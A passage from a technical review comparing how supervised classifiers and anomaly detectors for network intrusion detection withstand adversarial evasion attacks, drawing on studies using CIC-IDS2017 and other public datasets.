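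The attack hardly affected the tree-based classifiers and badly damaged the 1D-CNN, whose detection rate ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across the five seeds. In absolute terms, both anomaly detectors did worse than every supervised classifier, including the 1D-CNN.

Ranking the detectors by share retained gives a different order, with the autoencoder close behind the FT-Transformer and far ahead of the 1D-CNN. But the autoencoder would flag only 29 of 1,000 altered attacks, while the 1D-CNN would flag 187, so the share retained is a poor reason to choose the autoencoder. A detector that flagged 1% of all traffic at random would catch 1% of attacks, altered or not. The autoencoder caught altered attacks at about three times that rate. The isolation forest caught them at half that rate, which is less often than it flagged benign traffic.

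The before-and-after figures for the anomaly detectors may not describe the same flows. The 10.5% and 4.6% are plain averages over the six families, so the 32 web attacks count as much as the 5,000 DoS flows. For the supervised classifiers, the search used a pooled sample of 2,253 flows per seed, which matches 500 from each of the four large families plus all the botnet and web flows. Zaro does not state which sample produced the 0.5% and 2.9%. If it was the pooled sample, the detection rates for the separate families imply starting rates of about 13.8% for the isolation forest and 5.6% for the autoencoder, of which the detectors retain 4% and 52%. If it was the full test set, the starting rates are 9.7% and 4.7%, and the detectors retain 5% and 62%. The choice of sample therefore makes little difference, and both detectors miss at least 97% of altered attacks either way.

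Most of the attacks the anomaly detectors caught at the start were port scans. The isolation forest flagged 61.0% of port scans and no more than 1.7% of any other family. The autoencoder flagged 17.9% of port scans, under 5% of DoS and botnet flows, and almost nothing else. Yet the average AUROC was 0.88 for the isolation forest and 0.90 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder flagged no web attacks, even though its AUROC on them was 0.95.

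Results from detectors that caught few attacks to begin with may be weak evidence about robustness, but the isolation forest caught a respectable 61% of port scans at a realistic threshold. After the attacks were altered, it caught at most about 3%, even assuming that every altered attack it still flagged was a port scan. This drop occurred even though the isolation forest had learned nothing about attacks that an adversary could exploit.

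The comparison is less fair to anomaly detection in other respects. Zaro included the isolation forest and the autoencoder as simple reference points, and both can have open acceptance regions. A one-class support vector machine, a Gaussian mixture or local outlier factor, whose regions are closed, might have done better. The supervised classifiers also had a large advantage because they had trained on the same families that the attacker altered. Finally, Zaro reports the anomaly detectors' results under attack only at ε = 0.5, the budget meant as a stress test. At budgets up to 0.2, no attack brought any supervised classifier below 90.9%, but it is unknown how far the anomaly detectors' rates, which started lower, would have fallen.

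### Why the tree models hardly changed

An attempt to evade a detector can fail because the detector is robust or because the search for evasive changes was poor. Tree models are hard to search because their scores change only in jumps, so trying a few values of each feature can miss the value that would have worked. Zaro therefore ran a second search that used the thresholds in the models' trees. At ε = 0.5, the random forest still flagged 99.3% of altered attacks and XGBoost flagged 99.2%.

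Zaro then replaced the search with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each flow, a solver checks whether any permitted combination of changes brings the score below the threshold. If the solver proves that none does, the flow is certified, which means no attacker within the budget can make the model miss it by any method.

| Budget | Random forest, share certified | XGBoost, share certified |
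|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ε = 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The ranges arise because the solver left 49 flows undecided. It checked up to 200 flows for each combination of family, seed and budget, and found 55 alterations that evaded a model. The solver's results are much stronger than detection rates from any search, but they apply only to the sampled flows, these trained models and this set of permitted changes.

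That last condition may explain much of the robustness. The attacker could not alter 40 of the 82 features, including the statistics of the victim's replies and the control flags in packet headers. Zaro suspects that many of the trees' tests use those features, but has not checked. If so, the attacker could not alter the evidence the classifiers relied on, and the result is due more to the choice of alterable features than to the use of decision trees. The trees' near-perfect detection of unaltered attacks is not a good explanation either, since *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that detectors with higher initial accuracy tend to be less robust.

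Many of the altered flows could not have existed because their features contradicted each other. Bytes per second, for example, must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro audited eight such relationships and found that, on average, 74% to 93% of altered flows violated a given relationship, depending on the attack and budget. Recalculating the dependent features after every step made little difference. With recalculation, at ε = 0.5, the random forest flagged 99.7% of altered attacks, XGBoost 99.4%, the FT-Transformer 65.6% and the 1D-CNN 20.7%. Recalculation does not guarantee that real packets could produce the flows, so the experiment remains a feature-space attack. Zaro did not report the same check for the anomaly detectors.

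### A comparison that favours the isolation forest

A traffic-space attack on both kinds of detector produced a result much more favorable to anomaly detection. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues tested two anomaly detectors (an isolation forest and KitNET, the set of autoencoders inside Kitsune) and four supervised classifiers (logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network). They ran each model once with Kitsune's packet statistics and once with flow features.

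The attacker could, within limits, change the timing of its packets and add new ones. It knew which features the detector used but not the model, and received no scores or verdicts. Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic on a test network and confirmed that the attacks still worked, though flooding attacks lost some bandwidth.

They report evasion as a share of the traffic that each detector had caught beforehand. Multiplying what remained by the initial detection rate gives the share of all malicious traffic that each model still flagged:

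| Detector | Botnet, packet features | DDoS, packet features | Botnet, flow features | DDoS, flow features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest (anomaly) | 62% | 73% | 56% | 66% |
| KitNET (anomaly) | 0.5% | 43% | 60% | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 41% | 27% | 57% | 46% |
| Decision tree | 36% | 27% | 63% | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 54% | 18% | 15% | 44% |
| Neural network | 53% | 45% | 54% | 35% |

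The isolation forest was the best detector in three of the four settings. On DDoS traffic with flow features, both anomaly detectors beat all four supervised classifiers. Practically all of the isolation forest's alerts on the unaltered test data in that setting were genuine, so a loose threshold does not explain its lead. A loose threshold may have helped it with packet features, where 15% of its alerts on DDoS traffic were false, compared with 1% for the support vector machine. Han and colleagues did not equalize the models' false-positive rates.

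KitNET shows that classing a model as an anomaly detector does little to predict its robustness. It caught 92% of the unaltered botnet packets but practically none of the altered ones, the worst result of any model. Han and colleagues suggest that this is partly because KitNET divides features into groups. The 10% of features that the attack exploited most were spread across more than half of the groups, so a few changes could influence much of the final score.

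The isolation forest comes first here and last in Zaro's test, probably partly because the attacks differed. Han and colleagues' attacker trained a substitute model and relied on transfer, which is an easier test for any detector that differs greatly from the substitute. They also tried an older white-box attack that used each detector's own output. Against the isolation forest, this attack evaded detection for at most 13% of the previously detected traffic in one setting and almost none in the other three, whereas their transfer attack succeeded on 18% to 37%. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so having it should never lead to a worse result. The white-box search had therefore failed, and Han and colleagues note that models without continuous outputs, such as isolation forests, are difficult to optimise against. Zaro's search worked directly on the scores, without a gradient,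 and cut the isolation forest's detection to almost nothing.

The attacks also started much further from benign traffic. Han and colleagues' isolation forest caught about 90% of them before any alteration, compared with Zaro's 10.5%. As the argument about separation predicts, the DDoS traffic was the hardest to disguise from Kitsune. Its unaltered packets had reconstruction errors many orders of magnitude larger than those of the other attacks, and the attacker's budget was often too small to bring them into the normal range.

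In other direct tests, neither kind was consistently more robust. The attack in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) evaded each of six detectors in more than 90% of cases on average. Kitsune was the least affected of the six and Whisper the most, and these were the only two anomaly detectors tested. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) compares an isolation forest with three supervised tree models on traffic from connected devices. A random forest, one of the supervised models, was the least affected when the task was only to tell benign traffic from malicious.

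Outside network security, *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) makes the same argument for closed acceptance regions, but adds that they reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. Zaro's anomaly detectors lost accuracy in this way without becoming more robust, while Han and colleagues' isolation forest gained some robustness with little loss in initial detection.

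### Attacks missing from the training data

Labels should help most when the test attacks are altered versions of known ones. Anomaly detectors should compare better on new types of attack, since they don't rely on attack examples. Zaro tested this by removing one attack family at a time from the supervised training data, retraining the classifiers and measuring how many unaltered flows of the missing family they flagged. Removing a family doesn't affect the anomaly detectors, because every family is already new to them.

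| Family held out | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
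| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

All four supervised classifiers did better on average than either anomaly detector, even on attacks absent from their training data. For the neural networks, though, this lead depends on the DDoS family, which was hardly new because it probably resembles the DoS traffic that stayed in the training data. Without DDoS, the isolation forest averages 12.6%, above the 1D-CNN at 11.0% and the FT-Transformer at 7.4%. The random forest remains far ahead at 71.4%.

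Port scans are the only family on which an anomaly detector did best, and even there the averages combine very different results from different seeds. The random forest flagged 80.8% to 85.1% of unfamiliar port scans with two of the five seeds, and 22.9% to 25.9% with the other three. The FT-Transformer flagged 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. Whether a classifier catches a new attack can thus depend on which flows were in its training sample, and a single run would be weak evidence about either kind of detector.

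Zaro also tried a compromise designed for unfamiliar inputs, training the tree models to identify the attack family. The models flagged a flow if an attack family was the most likely class or if they had low confidence that the flow was benign. This raised XGBoost's average to 52.7% and lowered the random forest's to 67.0%.

Xu and Liu (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, reached the opposite conclusion with other models on CIC-IDS2017. They held out botnet traffic and two slow denial-of-service attacks, Slowloris and Slowhttptest. Two neural networks trained on benign flows and the other attack types, and two anomaly detectors trained only on benign flows. The test used 13,261 unfamiliar attacks and as many benign flows. Their counts of correct and incorrect verdicts give these rates:

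| Detector | Unfamiliar attacks flagged | Benign flows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a standard neural network) | 17.5% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional network | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| One-class support vector machine | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Local outlier factor | 38.0% | 16.3% |

The one-class support vector machine caught more than three times as many attacks as either neural network, which is among the clearest results in favour of anomaly detection. But at its false-positive rate, it would also raise about 67,000 false alerts a day on the hypothetical network with a million daily flows, compared with about 2,500 for the multilayer perceptron. Lowering the perceptron's threshold until it raised as many false alerts would also increase its detection rate, but Xu and Liu did not measure by how much.

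Local outlier factor had a detection rate of 38.0% and raised far more false alerts than any other model. The paper's summary reports that it had high detection of unknown attacks, at 83.7%, but that figure is the share of benign flows it correctly let pass.

The one-class support vector machine's result also depends on which attacks were new. The model flagged 94.8% of Slowhttptest flows and 57.3% of Slowloris flows, but only 4.4% of botnet flows, less than its false-positive rate on benign traffic. Port scans were among the attacks the networks had trained on, and the model flagged only about 1% of them, although Zaro's isolation forest caught this family best. Different cleaning and scaling of the data may explain some of this contrast, but it also fits the earlier point that anomaly detectors differ in what they flag as unusual.

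Comparing AUROCs avoids the problem of unmatched thresholds, but it doesn't show how many attacks either kind would catch at a usable threshold. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about adding a simulated quantum layer to autoencoders, but it also compares an ordinary autoencoder with a supervised network built from the same encoder. It holds out each attack type in turn and averages the results.

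| Dataset | Supervised network, AUROC | Autoencoder, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.760 | 0.945 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.935 | 0.833 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.850 | 0.846 |

With the same method on three datasets, the autoencoder did better than the supervised network on one, worse on another and about equally well on the third, so a study that used only one dataset could have supported any of these conclusions. The supervised network also failed unevenly on NSL-KDD. It handled some new attacks well and others very badly, and the standard deviation of its AUROC was 0.271, compared with 0.047 for the autoencoder. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because Rasyidi and colleagues reported the best of several autoencoder designs on each dataset but had only one supervised design.

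Supervised models can also outperform anomaly detectors when labels are scarce. Chattopadhyay, Reti and Schotten (2026), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks*, labelled only 10% of their training data from CIC-IDS2017 and tested on later days of the recordings. Three supervised networks had AUROCs of 0.921 to 0.941, compared with 0.861 for an autoencoder trained on benign traffic. Their semi-supervised system, which learns from the labelled flows and cautiously adds unlabelled ones, had the highest AUROC at 0.973.

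Chattopadhyay and colleagues then disguised attacks by blending their features with those of benign traffic. Their system's AUROC fell by less than 4%, and they found the supervised models easier to evade. They give no such result for the autoencoder, so the study does not show which of the two basic kinds is more robust. They also report that evasion became more successful as the blending weight rose, which is puzzling because, by their formula, a higher weight keeps more of the original attack and should make it easier to detect.

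### Resisting altered attacks is not the same as detecting new ones

Results for altered attacks cannot replace results for unfamiliar ones, or the reverse, because the two tests cover different parts of the feature space. A robustness test examines a small box around each known attack. On Zaro's scale, a budget of 0.2 in each of 42 features moves a flow a straight-line distance of at most 0.2 × √42, or about 1.3, and leaves the other 40 features unchanged. A new type of attack need not lie inside any of these boxes. For instance, the victim may reply to it differently, which would change features that the perturbation leaves fixed.

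The linear test from the 50-feature model can be extremely robust to changes in known attacks and still miss new ones. If known attacks shift feature 1 by 8 instead of 4, the test flags more than 99.9% of them even after the attacker makes the best possible change of length 2. But it misses 99% of attacks with the same shift in feature 2, even when the attacker doesn't alter them.

Zaro measured this gap for the supervised classifiers. In the table, "altered" is the lowest detection rate under any attack tried at budgets up to 0.2, and "new" is the average detection rate over held-out families. The middle columns use a split by time, with the classifiers trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the latest 30%. The last two columns use a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds.

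| Classifier | 2017, altered | 2017, new | 2017 split by time, altered | 2017 split by time, new | 2018, altered | 2018, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 98.5% | 69.6% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 98.2% | 37.2% | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% | 80.3% | 18.2% | 96.3% | 28.5% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | – | – | – | – |

The gap appears for every model in every column pair. It ranges from about 16 points for the random forest on the 2018 data to about 72 for the FT-Transformer on the 2017 data. Testing on later traffic lowered both measures, most clearly for the 1D-CNN, so the random split had made that network look more robust than it was.

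Robustness was not much use for ranking the classifiers by how well they detected new attacks either. The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust on the 2017 data, but the random forest detected nearly twice as many new attacks. The FT-Transformer withstood alterations better than the 1D-CNN but did slightly worse on new attack families. The tree models did better than the neural networks on both measures, but four models give little statistical support for a finer ranking. The isolation forest detected port scans without having been trained on any, but missed almost all of them once the attacker altered them.

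Zaro reports no results for the anomaly detectors under the split by time or on the 2018 data, so the comparison between the two kinds rests on one dataset, divided at random. It also doesn't test altered attacks from a family missing from the training data, which an operator could face from a new and careful attacker. That test would remove the supervised classifiers' advantage of having trained on the same family of attack. The random forest detects about 76% of such attacks before they are altered and the isolation forest about 10%, but the experiments don't show how much altering them would lower either rate.

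## How much does the answer depend on what the attacker can change?

A test on altered attacks needs a rule for which changes the attacker can make. These rules differ widely between studies, sometimes enough to reverse the result for the same type of detector.

### Why traffic is not an image

Most evasion methods come from research on images, where an attacker can change each pixel independently and every pixel has the same range of values. But altered traffic must still reach the victim and carry out the attack. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out that the receiving machine discards packets with faulty headers, and that changing the content of an attack on a database will probably make it harmless.

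Flow features also depend on one another. If a flow has n packets and lasts T seconds, then

mean gap between packets = T / (n − 1)

Eleven packets over 2 seconds have ten gaps that average 0.2 seconds. A feature-space attack could raise the mean gap to 0.3 seconds and leave the other features unchanged, but no traffic could produce that row, because ten gaps of 0.3 seconds take 3 seconds. If the attacker slowed the packets themselves, the duration would rise to 3 seconds, packets per second would fall from 5.5 to 3.7, and bytes per second would fall by a third. Some of these changes may raise the score that the attacker wants to lower.

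Gradient attacks almost always break such identities. In logarithms, the identity is log(mean gap) = log T − log(n − 1). Suppose all three terms have the same standard deviation, and FGSM moves each of them up or down by ε. The left-hand side then changes by −ε or ε, but the right-hand side changes by −2ε, 0 or 2ε, so the two sides cannot match. With unequal standard deviations, they would match only by coincidence. This helps explain why most of Zaro's altered flows had features that were inconsistent with each other.

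An attacker can influence even some features that describe the victim's replies. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) lists the victim's packets per second as a feature calculated from the victim's packet count and the flow's duration. An attacker can therefore lower that rate by prolonging the flow, without changing any reply.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, combine these restrictions into a score for how easily an attacker can alter each feature in real traffic:

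PS = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅)^(1/5)

- p₁ is 0 for addresses, ports, protocols and anything else the flow needs to function, and 1 otherwise.
- p₂ is lower for features with few possible values.
- p₃ is ½ + ½ · 2^(−k), where k is the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one.
- p₄ is 0 for features that the attacker cannot reach, such as the victim's replies, unless they correlate with features the attacker controls.
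- p₅ is ½ for features that depend on the whole flow, such as averages, and 1 otherwise.

A mean gap with many possible values and three correlated features would score (1 × 1 × 0.5625 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/5), or 0.78. That puts it in the medium group, since the high group starts at 0.87 and the low group contains only scores of zero. In a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 of 88 features are in the high group and 38 are in the low group. In UNSW-NB15, 18 of 47 features are in the high group and 25 are in the low group.

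The weights are a matter of judgement. A feature that is hard to alter may still be a poor sign of an attack. The low group includes the addresses and ports that Zaro removed because models can use them to memorise which machines launched the attacks.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) states that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what an attacker can achieve with real traffic. That is plausible when the feature-space attacker and the real-traffic attacker have the same budget, but a feature-space test with a small budget can also understate the threat. An attacker who sends packets ten times more slowly may multiply some timing features by ten. On Zaro's scale, this changes a typical feature by about 0.7, more than even the stress test allowed.

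### One forest collapses and another hardly moves

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about random forests. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj and colleagues trained three classifiers on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from connected devices. Their random forest was the most accurate on unaltered traffic, at 99.98%, but fell to 26.8% under FGSM at ε = 0.01, while a network they call a CNN kept 95.5%. In the other study, Zaro's random forest barely changed at a perturbation budget fifty times larger.

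| | Raj and colleagues | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Features open to change | All 30, including flow identifier, ports and timestamp | 42 of 82, with identifiers and timestamps removed |
| Scaling | Standardised raw values | Logarithms, then standardised |
| Attack on the forest | Transferred from the CNN | Transferred, query-based, tree-specific and an exact search |
| Limits on altered values | Budget only | Budget, training range, whole numbers where needed, minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum |
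| Measure | Accuracy over 12 classes, with benign flows altered too | Share of altered attacks flagged at a 1% false-positive rate |

Using a transferred attack does not explain the collapse. Zaro also transferred FGSM and PGD from a neural network, and the forest still flagged about 100% of the attacks at every budget. Most of the altered flows that fooled Raj and colleagues' forest also failed to fool the CNN they were designed for. The flows fooled the CNN at most 4.5% of the time and the forest 73.2% of the time, so at least 68.7% of them fooled the forest but not the CNN.

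The forest may have missed nearly every attack. Benign flows make up 66,299 of the 246,283 test flows, so a model that called everything benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score of 0.114, close to the forest's 26.8% and 0.116. This is an inference, and it conflicts with the paper's own remark that the forest failed on benign traffic. If the forest mostly mistook one type of attack for another instead, its accuracy would exaggerate the loss in detection, because accuracy over 12 classes counts those mistakes as errors even though an alert would still go out.

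Raj and colleagues blame the forest's thresholds, which a tiny change in one feature can cross. They did not test this explanation separately, and it cannot be a general rule, because Zaro's forest also uses thresholds and the exact search found few ways to evade it. Zaro's explanation, that the trees rely on features the attacker cannot alter, is also untested.

Scaling may matter more. If byte counts have a standard deviation of one million, a step of 0.01 is 10,000 bytes. That could turn a flow of 1,000 bytes into one of 11,000 bytes, or into an impossible one of −9,000. A budget of 0.01 on this scale can therefore allow a proportionally larger change than Zaro's budget of 0.5, which multiplies a typical feature by about 5. Such a step would affect a forest more than a neural network. A tree can place a threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 bytes, but those values differ by only 0.009 after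 scaling, so a network probably relies on larger differences elsewhere.

The forest may also have relied on the flow identifier or the timestamp, as Roy and Minu's boosted trees relied on timestamps. If timestamps in ACI-IoT-2023 had a standard deviation of one day, a step of 0.01 would move a flow by about 14 minutes, perhaps out of the period in which its type of attack took place. Neither this explanation nor the one about scaling has been tested, but repeating Raj and colleagues' attack without identifiers, and then with logarithms, would test both.

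*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* reports a result between these two. Alatawi transferred eight feature-space attacks from a neural network to other classifiers. The random forest's detection rate fell from 97% to 65%, and that of LightGBM, a form of boosted trees, fell from 98% to 87%. The lower figures combine altered and unaltered attack flows. Separating them using the published sample sizes implies that the forest detected about 29% of the altered flows and LightGBM about 75%. Both models use thresholds and were tested on the same altered flows, so the gap between them is further evidence that thresholds alone do not determine robustness.

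### Features the attacker cannot touch

Restrictions on the attacker can help a supervised classifier a great deal. If a linear classifier has weights wᵢ, an attacker with budget ε can lower its score by at most

ε · Σ |wᵢ|, summed over the alterable features

If a classifier relies only on features the attacker cannot change, the attacker cannot evade it by changing the others. Ordinary training is not designed to produce such a classifier, but it can do so if the fixed features predict the label well.

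For an autoencoder, the reconstruction error has two parts:

s(x) = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over alterable features + Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over fixed features

The attacker may be able to reduce more than just the first part, because each copied value x̂ᵢ can depend on every input, so changing one feature may improve the copy of another.

In this example, the detector uses three standardised features: bytes sent, packets sent and bytes in the victim's reply. The attacker controls the first two. The attacker sends requests of average size and receives an unusually large reply, so x = (0, 0, 3). The detector flags scores above 3.

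Suppose first that reply size is unrelated to the request in benign traffic. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns that bytes and packets sent rise together, and it always reconstructs the reply size as 0. It reconstructs the attack as (0, 0, 0), which gives a score of 9. Nothing the attacker sends can reduce this score, because all of the error comes from the reply size, which is fixed.

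Now suppose that all three features rise together in benign traffic. The autoencoder copies each feature as the average of the three:

| Input | Copy | Error on alterable features | Error on fixed feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (1, 1, 3) | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) | 0.89 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
| (2, 2, 3) | (2.33, 2.33, 2.33) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| (3, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

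The attacker can evade the detector by raising the two alterable features by 1, without changing the reply. The autoencoder detected the attack because the reply was too large for the request, so the attacker can make the request larger to match.

Whether an attacker can remove all of an autoencoder's reconstruction error depends partly on the size of its code. A linear autoencoder copies an input x perfectly only if x = Vc for some code c. Each feature the attacker can't change adds one equation that c must satisfy. If there are no more of these fixed features than numbers in the code, the attacker can usually solve the equations by making large enough changes to the other features. Zaro's feature set has 40 fixed features and the autoencoder's code has 16 numbers, so a linear version would usually leave some error. That error exposes the attack only if it exceeds the detection threshold,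 and Zaro's autoencoder missed most attacks even before anyone altered them.

The same problem arises in the 50-feature model. Suppose the attack shifts one feature that the attacker cannot alter, 24 other features are also fixed, and the attacker can set the remaining 25 to any value. The best choice against the sum of squares is to set all 25 to their benign averages. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rates are:

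| Detector | Shift of 4, before | Shift of 4, after | Shift of 8, before | Shift of 8, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear test on the shifted feature | 95% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Sum of squares, all 50 features | 21% | 0.3% | 99% | 76% |
| Sum of squares, 25 fixed features only | 35% | 35% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The error from the fixed features remains in the sum over all 50 features, but the threshold also allows for normal variation in the 25 features that the attacker has set to their averages. An anomaly detector that uses only the fixed features avoids this problem. Like the linear test, it cannot be manipulated, though it still catches fewer attacks when the shift is small. Both kinds of detector can therefore benefit from fixed features, provided that the attack leaves traces in them.

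Experiments on industrial sensors support both sides of the argument about reconstruction error. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked autoencoders that monitor water distribution. One attack replaced current readings with normal readings from an earlier day. When the attacker controlled less than 95% of the features, this caused more alarms, because the replayed readings did not fit the genuine ones. An attack that accounted for the relationships between sensors was far more effective. On data from a real test plant, it cut the detection rate from 68% to 12% by changing the readings of 4 of 82 sensors.

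An attacker who can falsify a sensor can hide an abnormal reading directly. A network attacker usually cannot falsify the victim's replies, so the second result may overstate the danger for network traffic. It still shows that many fixed features do not guarantee a large remaining error.

*NetGuise* (2026) shows that evasion can become much less successful when the attacker controls a smaller share of the input. Its method disguises traffic from a censor's classifier by altering only the first 30 packets. On the stricter of two measures, the disguise succeeded 82.4% of the time when the classifier examined only those 30 packets, 43.6% when it examined 50, and 26.1% when it examined 100. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed about the same. The attacker did not respond by altering later packets, so the test shows the benefit of examining packets the attacker cannot change,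 but not of longer observation in general.

### Is evasion practical outside the laboratory?

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that most published attacks would be impractical against a deployed detector. An outsider cannot edit the feature values, probably does not know which features the detector uses, and receives no verdicts from it. The attacker must also produce valid traffic that still does harm. If an attacker had enough access to the detector to submit inputs and read its output, they argue, the organisation would have a more serious problem than adversarial examples.

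Their review identifies three more realistic approaches, each with a drawback:

- **Blind changes**, such as random padding, require no knowledge of the model, but they may make an attack easier to detect.
- **Indirect signals**, such as response times, may reveal how the detector reacts, but they also vary with the load on the network, and collecting them takes time.
- **A substitute model** requires suitable training data. One attack on botnet detectors, by Debicha and colleagues, assumed access to half of the target's training data.

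elShehaby and Matrawy add that a detector may change before the attacker is ready. They tested this with three supervised classifiers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, retraining each one daily on a mixture of old and new data. The attacker knew the first day's model completely and could edit all the feature values, but did not update the attack afterwards. These are the detection rates under PGD:

| Classifier | Unaltered attacks | Altered, same model | After one retraining | After two retrainings |
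|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| CNN | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining made the old attack less effective, although the fully connected network still missed about 14% of altered attacks after two rounds. The paper's main accuracy figures are less useful for judging evasion because the researchers also altered benign flows. The CNN's accuracy fell to 58.4% on the first day mainly because it flagged about three-quarters of the altered benign flows, not because it missed many attacks.

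For the support vector machine to recover completely, its weights would have had to change a great deal overnight. That may be easier in this dataset than on a real network, since the dataset's creators staged different attacks on different days. The experiment provides no direct evidence about anomaly detectors. Retraining would move their boundaries too, but if they learn from all traffic that raises no alert, an attacker can try to poison them, as Kravchik and colleagues did.

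The main reply to this argument comes from traffic-space tests, which alter the traffic itself. elShehaby and Matrawy write that existing attacks of this type have not been tested to see whether the altered traffic remains harmful, but Han and colleagues replayed their altered traffic and confirmed that the attacks still worked. Hashemi and colleagues more than halved Kitsune's detection rate by altering packets from outside the network. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes another method that changes only outgoing packets as the attacker sends them. This method evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

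These results show that evasion does not depend on impossible feature values. They are weaker evidence that an attacker can succeed with little knowledge of the detector, since Hashemi and colleagues' attacker had an exact copy of the detector and Han and colleagues' attacker knew its features. Evading detection by altering traffic is also difficult. *PLAA* (2026) reports that methods for generating altered traffic still have low success rates, damage the original attack and require expert knowledge. Bunzel and Siwakoti found that an attack that worked in memory lost most of its effect when they saved it as packets.

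elShehaby and Matrawy do not claim that detectors are safe. They consider blind changes the most practical form of evasion, even though the results are inconsistent, and expect retraining to have little effect on them because they do not use the model's gradient.

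## What can the public intrusion datasets show?

Most of the tests described so far used a few public datasets. Zaro, Xu and Liu, Hashemi and colleagues, Rasyidi and colleagues, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues all used CIC-IDS2017, so any fault in its five days of traffic can affect all of their results. A fault that makes attacks easy to recognise can also make disguising them seem harder than it is.

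### How the datasets were made

Real traffic contains private information, and it is hard to tell which parts are malicious. Researchers therefore usually build a test network, simulate ordinary users, launch attacks at known times and label the recorded traffic.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of benign traffic | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 99 | 1999 | About 5 million connections | Simulated US Air Force network | Denial of service, probing, remote access, privilege escalation |
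| NSL-KDD | 2009 | 148,517 connections | Selected from KDD Cup 99 | The same four families |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | About 2.5 million flows | Practice network of 45 hosts, plus a hardware traffic generator | Nine families, including exploits, fuzzing and worms |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | 2.8 million flows | Software agents that imitate 25 users | Denial of service, port scans, password guessing, botnet, web attacks, infiltration, Heartbleed |
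| Kitsune captures | 2018 | Nine captures of packets | Surveillance cameras, and a Wi-Fi network of nine devices and three PCs | One per capture, including Mirai, floods, interception, fuzzing and scanning |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | About 16 million flows | Similar design to CIC-IDS2017, with 500 hosts | Similar to CIC-IDS2017 |

*Network Intrusion Detection* describes KDD Cup 99 as one of the earliest public datasets and NSL-KDD as a later version that addresses some of its shortcomings. One of these was a very large number of duplicate records.

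The quality of the benign traffic matters most for anomaly detectors because they learn only from it. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) argue in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* that researchers usually neglect how much their results depend on this quality. If the features of simulated traffic vary half as much as those of real traffic, then in the 50-feature model an attack 4 standard deviations from the benign mean on the real network would be 8 away in the simulated data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the sum-of-squares detector would catch 99% of such attacks instead of 21%, whereas the linear test would improve only from 95% to nearly 100%. After the attacker's best change of length 2 on the standardised scale, the sum-of-squares detector would still catch 46% instead of 0.06%. Overly regular benign traffic can therefore make detectors, especially anomaly detectors, look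 more accurate and robust than they are. Zaro's anomaly detectors missed most attacks despite this possible advantage.

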